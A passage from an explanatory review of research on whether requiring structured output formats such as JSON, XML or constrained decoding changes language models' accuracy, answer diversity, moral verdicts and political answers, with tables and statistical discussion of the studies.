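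Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku read each reply and extract the answer. Kurt rescored their recorded freeform replies for one Last Letter prompt. Accuracy was 35 percent with a strict text pattern, 57 percent with Claude's reading, and 61 percent with a handful of looser patterns. The freeform score thus depended on repair work that structured output makes unnecessary, which is a fair point for anyone comparing the cost of two products. But lenient scoring is better for measuring what a model decides, because "e-S-S-E" and "ESSE" are the same answer. And since Claude apparently missed some right answers in the freeform text, its mistakes in this sample would have understated the format's harm.

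The rerun also measures something narrower than the original study. Both of Kurt's Last Letter figures come from a prompt that asks for JSON, and software enforced the format in only one of the two runs. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of constrained decoding and can't show whether asking for JSON had already lowered accuracy. Kurt's freeform prompt scored 66 percent without enforcement, but the JSON prompt also told the model it was an expert in word puzzles, so the two aren't comparable by Kurt's own standard. The rise from 73 to 77 percent is also small, at about six of Last Letter's 150 test questions.

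Tam and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI service that makes the output follow a given schema (a specification of the fields and their types). Accuracy fell from 94.6 percent with freeform text to 91.7 percent with the schema on GSM8K, and from 82.9 to 81.8 percent on Shuffled Objects, but rose from 83.1 to 86.1 percent on Last Letter. These differences are no larger than the typical variation from rewording the prompt.

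### A paired test on GPT-4o

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used causal inference to study the dispute. They gave GPT-4o eight sets of problems, from school arithmetic to fault analysis in computer systems, and asked for answers in freeform text, JSON, XML or YAML. To keep the prompts comparable, they converted a single template from one format to the next. They also repeated the experiment with several personas in the system prompt.

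The analysis has three variables: the instructions, the output format and whether the answer is right. The instructions, the format, both or neither might affect whether the answer is right. The researchers drew five causal diagrams to cover these possibilities, including two in which both have an effect. They then used statistical tests to select a diagram for each task and format.

The main one for formats is McNemar's test, which most of the later studies use as well. It leaves out every question that has the same result under both formats. Suppose $b$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. If the format has no effect on accuracy, each change was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

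$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \quad \text{when } b \neq c.$$

Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. The test does not detect losses and gains that cancel out.

Yuan and colleagues report no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios cover only 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each counted at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, the format had an effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2 to 96.5 percent, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0 to 97.7 percent. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests on average, so these two may be accidents.

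Some of the 43 cases of no effect are inconclusive, however. On a test of computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25 percent in freeform text and 33 percent in JSON. This eight-point difference is among the 43 because its $p$ was 0.179, presumably because the set was small. The causal diagrams don't help here. The researchers set the format themselves, so the study is essentially a paired experiment, and its sample sizes limit which differences it can detect.

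Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the large accuracy losses reported in 2024. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4.1 behaved much like GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was consistently resilient. Among small open models, Yuan and colleagues found format effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests, on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four models available only through a provider's service. The reasoning tasks were MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) and ZebraLogic (500 puzzles that use clues to determine who owns what). Each model answered in freeform text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents. As in the 2024 study, the structured replies had separate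 places for the reasoning and the answer.

They scored an answer as right even if the reply broke the format. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers by rule, but the program kept missing correct answers inside the markup. When a language model judged whether the answer matched the solution, the loss was 6.6 points, so about a third of the original figure came from scoring errors.

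Six open models, three tasks and four formats, each with and without constrained decoding, give 144 comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in 76 of them by McNemar's test, and 72 of those differences were losses. If there were no real effects, about seven significant results would be expected by chance, split evenly between losses and gains. Losses were most common on MATH-500 (40 of 48 comparisons) and least common on GPQA Diamond, which has fewer questions, making the test less able to detect a difference.

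The table shows each model's average change in accuracy over the three tasks and four formats, with its optional thinking mode off.

| Model | Freeform accuracy (%) | Change when the prompt asks for the format (points) | Change when software also enforces it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
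| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Model size explains little of the difference in accuracy loss. Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but one lost about six times as much accuracy as the other when asked for a format. The smallest model lost less than either Qwen model, although its accuracy was lower to begin with.

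The five models tested on writing also lost between 5 and 16 points for quality, as scored by a language-model judge, when asked to write directly in LaTeX. Removing the LaTeX commands before scoring made little difference, so the commands themselves apparently weren't the only reason for the lower scores.

#### How the loss divides

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from that of enforcing it by comparing replies to the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. The prompt contained the format's grammar and two solved examples. The request lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by about 1.6 more. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant loss or gain in accuracy at some stage, and 36 of these already showed it without enforcement.

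Enforcing the required format raised the share of valid replies from 56 to 92 percent, but accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for freeform text. If formatting errors had caused the loss, fixing them should have restored accuracy. The loss was concentrated among questions where the structured reply was much shorter or much longer than the freeform one, which suggests that asking for a format changes how the model works through a problem.

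#### Three newer closed models

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost no accuracy on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. On ZebraLogic, GPT-5.4 nano gained between 7 and 14 points, depending on the format, and Grok gained up to 12. Lee and colleagues read 100 random cases per model in which only the structured reply was right. In most, the freeform reply contained a genuine reasoning error. They think the template helped the models work through the clues in order. These gains are good for developers, but they also show that the format changed the models' answers.

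Some gains in the study are of a different kind. OLMo 3.1 abandoned a puzzle and guessed in 16 percent of its freeform replies, and a mandatory reasoning field prevented this. SmolLM3 scored below chance on GPQA Diamond in freeform text, so almost any restriction to valid options could raise its score.

GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON but badly with enforced XML. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell 59 points below freeform in XML and 29 points below in LaTeX. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and in place of an answer it would write something like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and enforcement, it scored 29.5 percent, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's practice with JSON did not carry over to other grammars. Whatever the cause, a model's accuracy can depend heavily on the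 notation, even when the two fields are the same.

### Is enforcement harmless?

The 1.6 points encouraged the view that constrained decoding costs almost nothing once the prompt has asked for the format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that it can only help, provided the prompt and the expected format stay the same. They fix the reasoning and look at the final answer. Let $y^*$ be the right answer in its required form, and let $Z_i$ be the total probability of the tokens that the format allows at step $i$ on the way to it. Blocking the other tokens gives

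$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{\prod_i Z_i} \ge P(y^*),$$

since no $Z_i$ exceeds 1. The probability of the right answer can't fall, as long as the format permits it.

The inequality is correct, but it depends on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as right, so they could disagree even about the same replies. Suppose a model gives the right answer in valid JSON 60 percent of the time, the right answer in broken JSON 20 percent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Its accuracy is 60 percent under strict scoring and 80 percent under lenient scoring. If enforcing the format leaves it with 70 percent right answers, all in valid JSON, its accuracy rises ten points under strict scoring and falls ten under lenient scoring. The proof also treats the reasoning as fixed. If the reasoning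 is in a JSON field, the software constrains that too, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the effect is then indeterminate in general.

They tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With matched prompts and formats, constrained decoding generally equalled or beat unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 percent, came from rules that use knowledge about the answer, such as requiring a Last Letter answer to have exactly four letters. Enforcing the format alone helped less. They also found that models often reason worse inside JSON than in free text, which they, like Lee and colleagues, attribute to the prompt.

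*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on how models run in practice, reports the opposite. Requesting a format had little effect on accuracy or even improved it, and the losses came from enforcing the format and varied by model. The tests included Qwen3 8B, which lost 6.6 points from the request alone in the study by Lee and colleagues. An early run for the book seemed to show a 27-point effect from the request, but the model's thinking mode had been left on in the freeform condition, and those replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. The two studies used different tasks and software, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict, so the division of the loss into 3.9 and 1.6 points is best read as a result for one set of models and tasks.

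The 1.6-point difference between enforced and free output also mixes two effects. Janghoon Lee (2026) points out in *Repair, Not Improvement* that a grammar both limits which tokens the model can write and determines where the reply ends.

Janghoon Lee tested the effects of shortening the output and restricting its wording separately. Small Qwen3 models had to pick one of ten tools (programs that a model can call) for each request or reply that none was suitable. The models could write freely in the first condition and were stopped after a single line in the second. In the third, they were stopped after a line and could output only the ten names or "None". For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered accuracy on requests with no suitable tool by 20.0 points, and adding the restriction raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions would have shown a loss of half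 a point and missed both effects.

In four of six combinations of model and language, the whole package made the models significantly worse at declining to call a tool, by as much as 29.5 points. It made them better at choosing a tool when one was needed. The models could always decline by answering "None", but the format made these models readier to call a tool. Lee and colleagues had excluded function calling from their conclusions because the constraint there determines which answers are possible as well as how they are written.

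Enforcing a format can also lower accuracy sharply when the format leaves no room for reasoning. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on a schema that contained only an answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. With enforcement, nearly nine in ten replies were valid but wrong, up from about half.

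The effect of a required format may depend on how the model was trained. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with models further trained to follow instructions. Across 11 models, the base models often did better with constrained decoding. The instruction-tuned models frequently did worse on tasks where they had to generate text, though their performance on classification held steady. Token probabilities suggest that this happened because enforcing the format pushed these models away from their usual phrasing towards less probable tokens. Adding more solved examples to the prompt helped.

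### Long schemas and spare capacity

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tests whether required formats lower accuracy only when a model has little capacity to spare. It compares two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). The main test uses 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set.

The JSON in this study is much more demanding than the two-field object in the earlier studies. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list each known value with its unit and role, name potential pitfalls, and write every step with a description, inputs, a result and a check. It then had to give an alternative method and the final answer. In total, the format has 25 different fields, some repeated for every step.

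Such a schema requires more content as well as a different form, so a drop in accuracy might not be due to JSON. Fan therefore added a control prompt that requires nearly all of the same content in ordinary prose under headings. The difference in accuracy between a short "think step by step" prompt and this detailed prose prompt measures the effect of the extra content, and the difference between the detailed prose prompt and JSON measures the effect of the notation.

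| Model | Short prompt (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet's accuracy stayed at about 89 percent whatever the prompt required. Haiku and GPT-4o mini each lost about 8 points when the prompt required extra content, and a further 28 and 19 points, respectively, when it also required the notation. XML lowered accuracy about as much as JSON. On GSM8K, where all four models scored at least 90 percent with the short prompt, JSON changed accuracy by no more than four points in either direction.

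#### Truncation

Most of Haiku's fall in accuracy came from a limit on reply length. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49 percent of Haiku's JSON replies hit that limit, nearly always without a right answer. Accuracy in JSON rose from 52.5 to 81.7 percent with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and to 84.0 percent with 8,192, which is still 4.7 points below the short prompt. This also undermines the prose control for this model. With a higher limit, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than it had in detailed prose, so the 28 points can't all be due to notation.

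Fan calls the token limit a form of capacity, but the developer sets that limit. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for a capacity limit in the model itself. Something other than a lack of tokens was lowering its accuracy, since none of its replies hit the limit and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens moved accuracy only from 34 to 36 percent.

#### Is it capacity?

Fan had no direct measure of a model's capacity, so Fan estimated it from the model's freeform accuracy on other hard benchmarks. This estimate predicts how much accuracy the model loses under a required format on the benchmark in question ($p = 0.004$). The rank correlation is moderate, at 0.50 across 16 pairs of model and benchmark, and the pairs come from only four models.

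Fan points to token use to explain the contrast between the two Claude models. Accuracy can't explain it, because Sonnet and Haiku did equally well with the short prompt. On the 77 problems that both solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. A model that needs seven times as many tokens for the same problem will run out of tokens sooner when a long schema is added. It is less certain whether token use also measures spare capacity when there are plenty of tokens available.

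The effect depended on the subject as well as its difficulty. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the long schema raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. The schema for these questions included an analysis of each option. Fan suggests that this analysis helps with law, whereas physics needs a step-by-step derivation.

Sonnet's stability did not hold when Fan later repeated the long-schema test. It scored 60 and 63 percent, down from 93 percent in the original batch, while its results with lighter formats stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider was running the model. That may be right, but accuracy fell only with the long schema, so people who used that schema still got less accurate results because of it.

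#### Ways of requiring structure

Fan also compared four ways of getting answers from GPT-4o mini on the same problems. The model scored 60 percent with the short prompt. It scored 51 percent with OpenAI's JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, and the difference from the short prompt was not statistically significant. With the long schema it scored 34 percent.

Accuracy was 10 percent with forced function calling, which requires the model to reply by calling a named program with the answer as an argument. In practice the model wrote nothing else, so it had no place to work out the solution. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o mini used it in only 8 of 100 cases and scored 57 percent. The 50-point loss therefore comes mainly from skipping the reasoning, as in Ray's answer-only schema, and has little to do with the notation.

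#### Claude Opus 4.7

To test whether a stronger model also loses accuracy, Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of 133 problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 96.2 percent with the short prompt to 91.0 percent in JSON. Ten answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. By the formula given earlier, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 9 percent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

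On GPQA Diamond the loss was 4.0 points, also not significant. Combining the two sets gives a $p$ of 0.024, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data. Adding a third set, of 500 very hard problems, raises $p$ to 0.17. On that set, the model lost 41 right answers with JSON and gained 40. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it starts its reply, the gap on AIME shrank to 2.3 points. These data neither establish nor rule out a loss of several points in Opus 4.7.

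### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy on competition mathematics when instructed to answer in JSON, but Fan found a loss of 36 points on the same kind of task. Fan's additional experiments allow a comparison under similar conditions.

| Study | Required JSON | Without JSON (%) | With JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 fields, limit of 8,192 tokens | 91.8 | 92.9 |
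| Fan | 2 fields | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Fan | An approach, a list of steps and an answer | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Fan | 25 fields, limit of 8,192 tokens | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Fan | 25 fields, limit of 2,048 tokens | 88.7 | 52.5 |

Both studies found that Haiku did at least as well in JSON when the schema had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. The large loss appeared only when a long schema was combined with a tight limit. With the limit that Lee and colleagues used, the long schema lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, or about five answers on 100 problems, with an uncertainty over three runs of more than three points either way.

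The tasks differ too, since Fan used only the hardest level of problems and MATH-500 also includes easier ones. This probably matters less than the schema. Haiku's freeform accuracy was around 90 percent in both studies, and in the study by Lee and colleagues it also lost no accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where it was right only 60 percent of the time. The GPQA result doesn't fit a simple version of the capacity view, in which any format should hurt a model that is struggling with the task. Filling in two fields may add too little work to have a measurable effect.

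GPT-4o mini followed a similar pattern but lost more accuracy with the long schema. It scored 59.0 percent with the short prompt, 58.3 with two fields, 47.1 with a list of steps, and 36.3 with the long schema. So JSON notation alone lowered even this model's accuracy very little. Most of the drop came from having to fill in many fields, and GPT-4o mini did considerably worse when it filled them in as JSON than when it covered the same points in prose.

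This result supports the view that form and content are separate more than the headlines suggest. A request for `{"reasoning": ..., "answer": ...}` changes little besides notation, and the newer closed models handled it without losing accuracy. But the same request raised one model's score on logic puzzles by 13 points, so it changed some of that model's decisions, and most of the open models still lost several points.

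### Evidence from late 2026

No published comparison seems to have measured this loss yet in the strongest models released in autumn 2026. Some results exist for models released shortly before then, mostly from studies whose main subject was something else.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, had eight sets of models write their final conclusions both freely and in a structured form. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the eight, scored about 2.7 in freeform and 0.064 points higher with structure. Six others also gained, and one lost 0.045 points. All these differences are far smaller than the roughly half-point gap between the best and worst models. But they are differences in average report quality, and two reports can score the same while recommending different treatments.

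*Prove What You Can* (2026) reports something similar for logic problems. Its schema is complex, with derivations that cite one another, but each part begins with a field for free reasoning. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of a simpler step-by-step method on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points above it on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 replies needed their format corrected. The simpler method also used a format, a lighter one with two fields, so the results don't show whether the lighter format itself lowers accuracy.

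Even a recent model can fail to produce the required format. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, each model had to give a verdict in JSON 872 times. The benchmark's program could read all of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies and 98 percent of those from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 34 percent of those from MiniMax-M3. Unreadable verdicts scored zero. A simple text search then found a clear verdict in all of MiniMax-M3's replies, and 70 percent of those verdicts were right.

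## Does equal accuracy mean equal decisions?

Several of the newer models kept their accuracy when they had to answer in JSON. That may be enough for anyone who only needs right answers. But a model can get the same score with different answers, as the 100-question example showed, and many of the decisions people ask a model to make have no right answer. A model can recommend a different restaurant or take the other side in a quarrel without changing its benchmark score. Researchers have to compare the choices themselves to find out whether format affects them.

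### Choosing one word from many

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, studied the question using one-word answers. Thirty of the 31 prompts ask for one member of a category, such as a tree, a cheese or a colour, and the last is "Pick a word." In plain chat, each prompt ends with an instruction to reply with one word only. For the JSON version, Parikh changed only that instruction, asking instead for a JSON object containing one field. No software enforced the format. Each of 44 models answered every prompt four times in each version.

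The main measure is answer-choice surprisal, which is higher the rarer a model's answer is among the replies of the other 43 models. An answer that makes up a share $p$ of those replies has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit and one that makes up an eighth scores 3. Parikh compared JSON answers only with other JSON answers.

JSON made the models' answers slightly more alike. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON ($p = 0.0002$), which is equivalent to going from an answer that makes up 29 percent of the other models' replies to one that makes up 33 percent. The effect was much larger on the prompt "Pick a word." The most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41 to 64 percent of all answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

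Parikh then looked at individual models and found 144 cases in which a model had a stable default in chat, meaning it kept giving an answer other than the most common one. Claude Fable 5, for example, kept naming gouda as its cheese. Parikh repeated the question in each case 20 more times in chat and 20 more in JSON. The distribution of answers shifted significantly in 76 cases, or 53 percent, though about eight of these shifts may be false alarms given the statistical correction Parikh used. The 53 percent doesn't apply to answers in general, because Parikh selected these cases for being unusual.

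JSON also created defaults that did not exist in chat. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as its colour in chat but did so in every JSON run. Asked for an occupation, it never chose carpenter in chat but did so in 90 percent of JSON runs. Models that agreed in chat could also give different answers in JSON. Both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra named mango as their fruit in all 20 chat runs. In JSON, Fable 5 named mango in 19 of 20 runs, while Terra named apple every time.

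These cases count against the argument that clear decisions survive a change of presentation. A model that answers "mango" 20 times out of 20 seems to have a settled preference, and we can be 95 percent confident that its probability of saying "mango" is at least 86 percent. If it then answers "apple" 20 times out of 20 in JSON, the same calculation gives a probability of at most 14 percent for "mango" in that format. The shift in log-odds is then at least 3.6, nine times the 0.4 used earlier to illustrate the effect of a tone. So repeating a question in one format, however often, can't establish that the answer will hold in another.

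#### What stayed the same

The changes were smaller when all the models' answers were combined. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON, and fewer than 4 percent of the JSON answers were words that no model had used in chat. In the three categories where the top answer changed, the top chat answer had only a weak lead. For insects, for example, "ant" led in chat with only 43 percent of the answers, and "butterfly" led in JSON.

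Only six of the 44 models had a significant change in surprisal when tested individually, all towards more common answers. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest change, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits. The other 38 may still have changed their answers, because a model that swaps one common answer for another keeps roughly the same surprisal. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answers less than most models, but its most frequent answer still differed in 7 of the 31 categories. With four runs per version, some of those differences will be due to chance.

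XML lowered surprisal about as much as JSON, but YAML and CSV, two plainer notations for data, had no reliable effect on average. Asking for the answer in square brackets raised surprisal by 0.13 bits, which means it widened the range of answers. Parikh's main explanation is that developers train models to answer in JSON and XML when the models use tools, and that this training pulls answers towards the obvious choice. However, the study used only one wording for each format, so the wording could account for some of the difference.

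For neutrality, it matters more that answers moved than which way they moved. Square brackets therefore depart from neutrality as much as JSON does. YAML also had a large effect on one prompt that its average doesn't show. It raised the share of "serendipity" from 41 to 65 percent, slightly more than JSON did.

Enforcing JSON in software had little effect beyond that of requesting it. On the 36 models that supported enforcement, surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when JSON was requested and 1.53 when it was enforced. Lee and colleagues had found the same pattern for accuracy in open models.

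### Flips and run-to-run variation

Parikh ran each format 20 times, which makes it possible to tell an effect of JSON from ordinary variation between runs. The best-known figures for questions with right answers lack that check. Lee and colleagues took the questions an open model answered correctly in freeform output and counted how many it got wrong in a required format. It got 24.1 percent wrong when the prompt asked for the format, and 25.9 percent wrong when software also enforced it.

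Those rates are much higher than the fall in accuracy would suggest. Freeform accuracy was 61.5 percent, so a flip rate of 24.1 percent means that about 15 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong. Accuracy with the requested format was 57.3 percent, about 4 points lower, so about 11 of every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Roughly a quarter of all results changed, but most of the changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

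It is less clear how many of them the format caused. Lee and colleagues took one sample per question at a temperature of 1.0, which means the software drew each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. Two freeform runs would therefore have disagreed on some questions too. A model with 61.5 percent accuracy might have a 61.5 percent chance of getting each question right, in which case a second freeform run would turn about 38.5 percent of its right answers wrong. A model with the same accuracy might instead always get the same questions right and the rest wrong, in which case a second run would turn none of them wrong.

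Interpreting the 24 percent would require running the freeform prompt again on the same questions and counting how many right answers become wrong. If the rate was 5 percent, the format would have caused most of the flips, but if it was 20 percent, most would have happened anyway. The net loss of 4 points is harder to attribute to random variation between runs, since rerunning the same prompt should produce about as many gains as losses.

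Flip rates exceeded 40 percent where the two replies differed most in length, but that doesn't settle whether the change in format caused the flips. A difficult question probably makes both the length and the answer less predictable, so two freeform runs might well show a similar pattern.

#### Why both formats need reruns

A format change can alter a model's decisions even when answers differ no more often between formats than between reruns in one format. Suppose a model says yes to a question 50 percent of the time in freeform output and always in JSON. Two freeform runs disagree half the time, and so do a freeform run and a JSON run. Comparing these two rates would show no effect, although switching to JSON doubles the probability of yes.

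Running each format twice solves this. Let $D_{AA}$ be the probability that two runs in format A disagree, $D_{BB}$ the same for format B, and $D_{AB}$ the probability that a run in A disagrees with a run in B. If the model says yes with probability $p$ in A and $q$ in B, then

$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA} + D_{BB}}{2} = (p-q)^2.$$

In the example, this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the square of the 50-point shift. With more than two options, the right-hand side becomes half the sum of the squared differences over all options. Averaged over many questions, the excess is zero only if the probabilities match on every question, because squares can't cancel out as gains and losses in accuracy do. Measuring the excess takes a lot of data, since a typical shift of 10 points in probability produces an excess of only 1 percentage point.

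The example is only slightly exaggerated. Parikh found that some models repeated their answers more in JSON than in chat. DeepSeek V3.2, for instance, gave 0.56 different answers per run in chat and 0.42 in JSON. A baseline from chat alone would be too high for such a model.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, doesn't remove the problem either. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a political questionnaire to eight open models under hundreds of combinations of wording, language and layout. As they lowered the temperature, the uncertainty in a model's choice of answer fell, but its sensitivity to small changes in the prompt rose, especially in the Qwen models. This is because a small shift in probability can change which answer is most probable. If the probability of yes is 52 percent under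 one layout and 48 percent under another, a model at temperature zero always answers yes under the first and no under the second. Its answers are consistent within each layout, but the 4-point shift between layouts looks like a complete reversal.

### Moral verdicts and political answers

A model's choice between mango and apple has no consequences, and there is no reason to prefer either. A choice with serious reasons on each side might be less likely to change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or withhold a verdict. It normally had to reply in JSON, giving a verdict and then an explanation.

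Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then varied the original prompt in three ways. In the first, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In the second, they moved the original instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. In the third, they sent the post with no instructions, and another model classified the advice that came back. For a baseline, they ran the original prompt three times. The table shows the results for 100 unedited posts, except for the baseline, which comes from the full collection of 2,939.

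| Model | Three runs of the same prompt did not all agree (%) | Verdict changed with explanation first (%) | Verdict changed with instructions in system prompt (%) | Verdict changed with no instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 8.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

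The baseline comes from three runs, which have more chances to disagree than two, so it is too high for a comparison between two prompts. But it is probably too low for these posts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and such verdicts are the most stable. The 100 test posts came in equal numbers from all four kinds of blame, so a larger share of them were contested. There were also no reruns of the altered prompts.

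GPT-4.1's figures of 21 and 39 percent are so far above 3.9 percent that run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 and 13 percent are much less conclusive with only 100 posts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to the posts, such as adding a remark about the weather, 7.5 percent of verdicts changed. Rerunning the prompt changed at least as many, so there is no sign that the edits themselves had an effect.

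The 55 percent for free answers partly reflects how hard they are to classify. Two people who labelled a sample agreed on only 66 percent of the five-way verdicts, but on 89 percent when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame. Dropping the instructions also changes more than the presentation, because the model is no longer told that a verdict is wanted, and in 21 percent of cases it didn't give one.

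The direction of the changes in verdict is better evidence, because rerunning one prompt should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in both directions. Across all the changes of format and instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2 percent of cases with the verdict-first format, and in 9.2 percent when they answered freely. The same model may therefore respond sympathetically to a person who describes a quarrel in a chat window, but blame them when an app asks for a verdict in JSON.

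Reasoning at length did not obviously help, since four models built to do so, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not report how often these models change their verdicts when simply rerun, so some of the changes may again be ordinary variation. Still, the result fits the earlier doubt that greater capacity would help with questions that have no right answer. Among the models whose reasoning was visible, verdicts were less stable on posts where the model checked or reconsidered its view.

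#### Political questionnaires

Debevc and colleagues used the Political Compass Test, in which a respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 propositions and receives an economic and a social score between −10 and +10. They found that a model's position shifted systematically when it first wrote a free answer and then chose the option that matched it. The direct comparison with multiple choice uses only 12 matched pairs of prompts per model, which is weak evidence for the size of the shift.

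They also showed how a response format can make a model appear to have an opinion. A model that always picked the first option on the list, "Strongly Disagree", would get a social score of +4.36, well towards the authoritarian end. A model that picked at random would score in the centre on average. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but its answers to individual propositions leaned left or right no more consistently than chance would produce. Its score looked moderate because it hardly responded to the content of the propositions.

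Some evidence suggests that changing the output format has little effect on accuracy. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had open models predict how real people in the United States and Germany had answered political surveys, based on a short description of each person. In one condition, the model chose an option in JSON, and in another, it answered freely and then classified its own answer. The two methods differed by only about 0.02 to 0.03 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. JSON scored higher on three surveys and lower on the fourth.

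This again compares averages, and the models were predicting other people's opinions, for which there is a right answer. In a more directly relevant test, Ahnert and colleagues changed the order and labels of the options and measured how consistent the JSON choices were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored 0.18 and those with 32 to 70 billion scored 0.74. Larger models were much more consistent, as the capacity view predicts, but even they did not always make the same choice.

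### How to show that a format is neutral

Finding no significant difference between two formats doesn't show that they are equivalent, because a small or noisy study will usually find no significant difference whether or not one exists. With 20 runs per condition, the experiment on approvals and denials in *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) could reliably detect only differences of 44 percentage points or more in the approval rate. It might easily miss a format's effect if that format raised approvals from 30 to 60 percent.

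In a very large study, by contrast, almost any real effect is statistically significant, so the useful information is how large the effect is. Debevc and colleagues make this point about their own study, which had 5,400 measurements per model. Nearly every factor they varied had a significant effect, including whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers.

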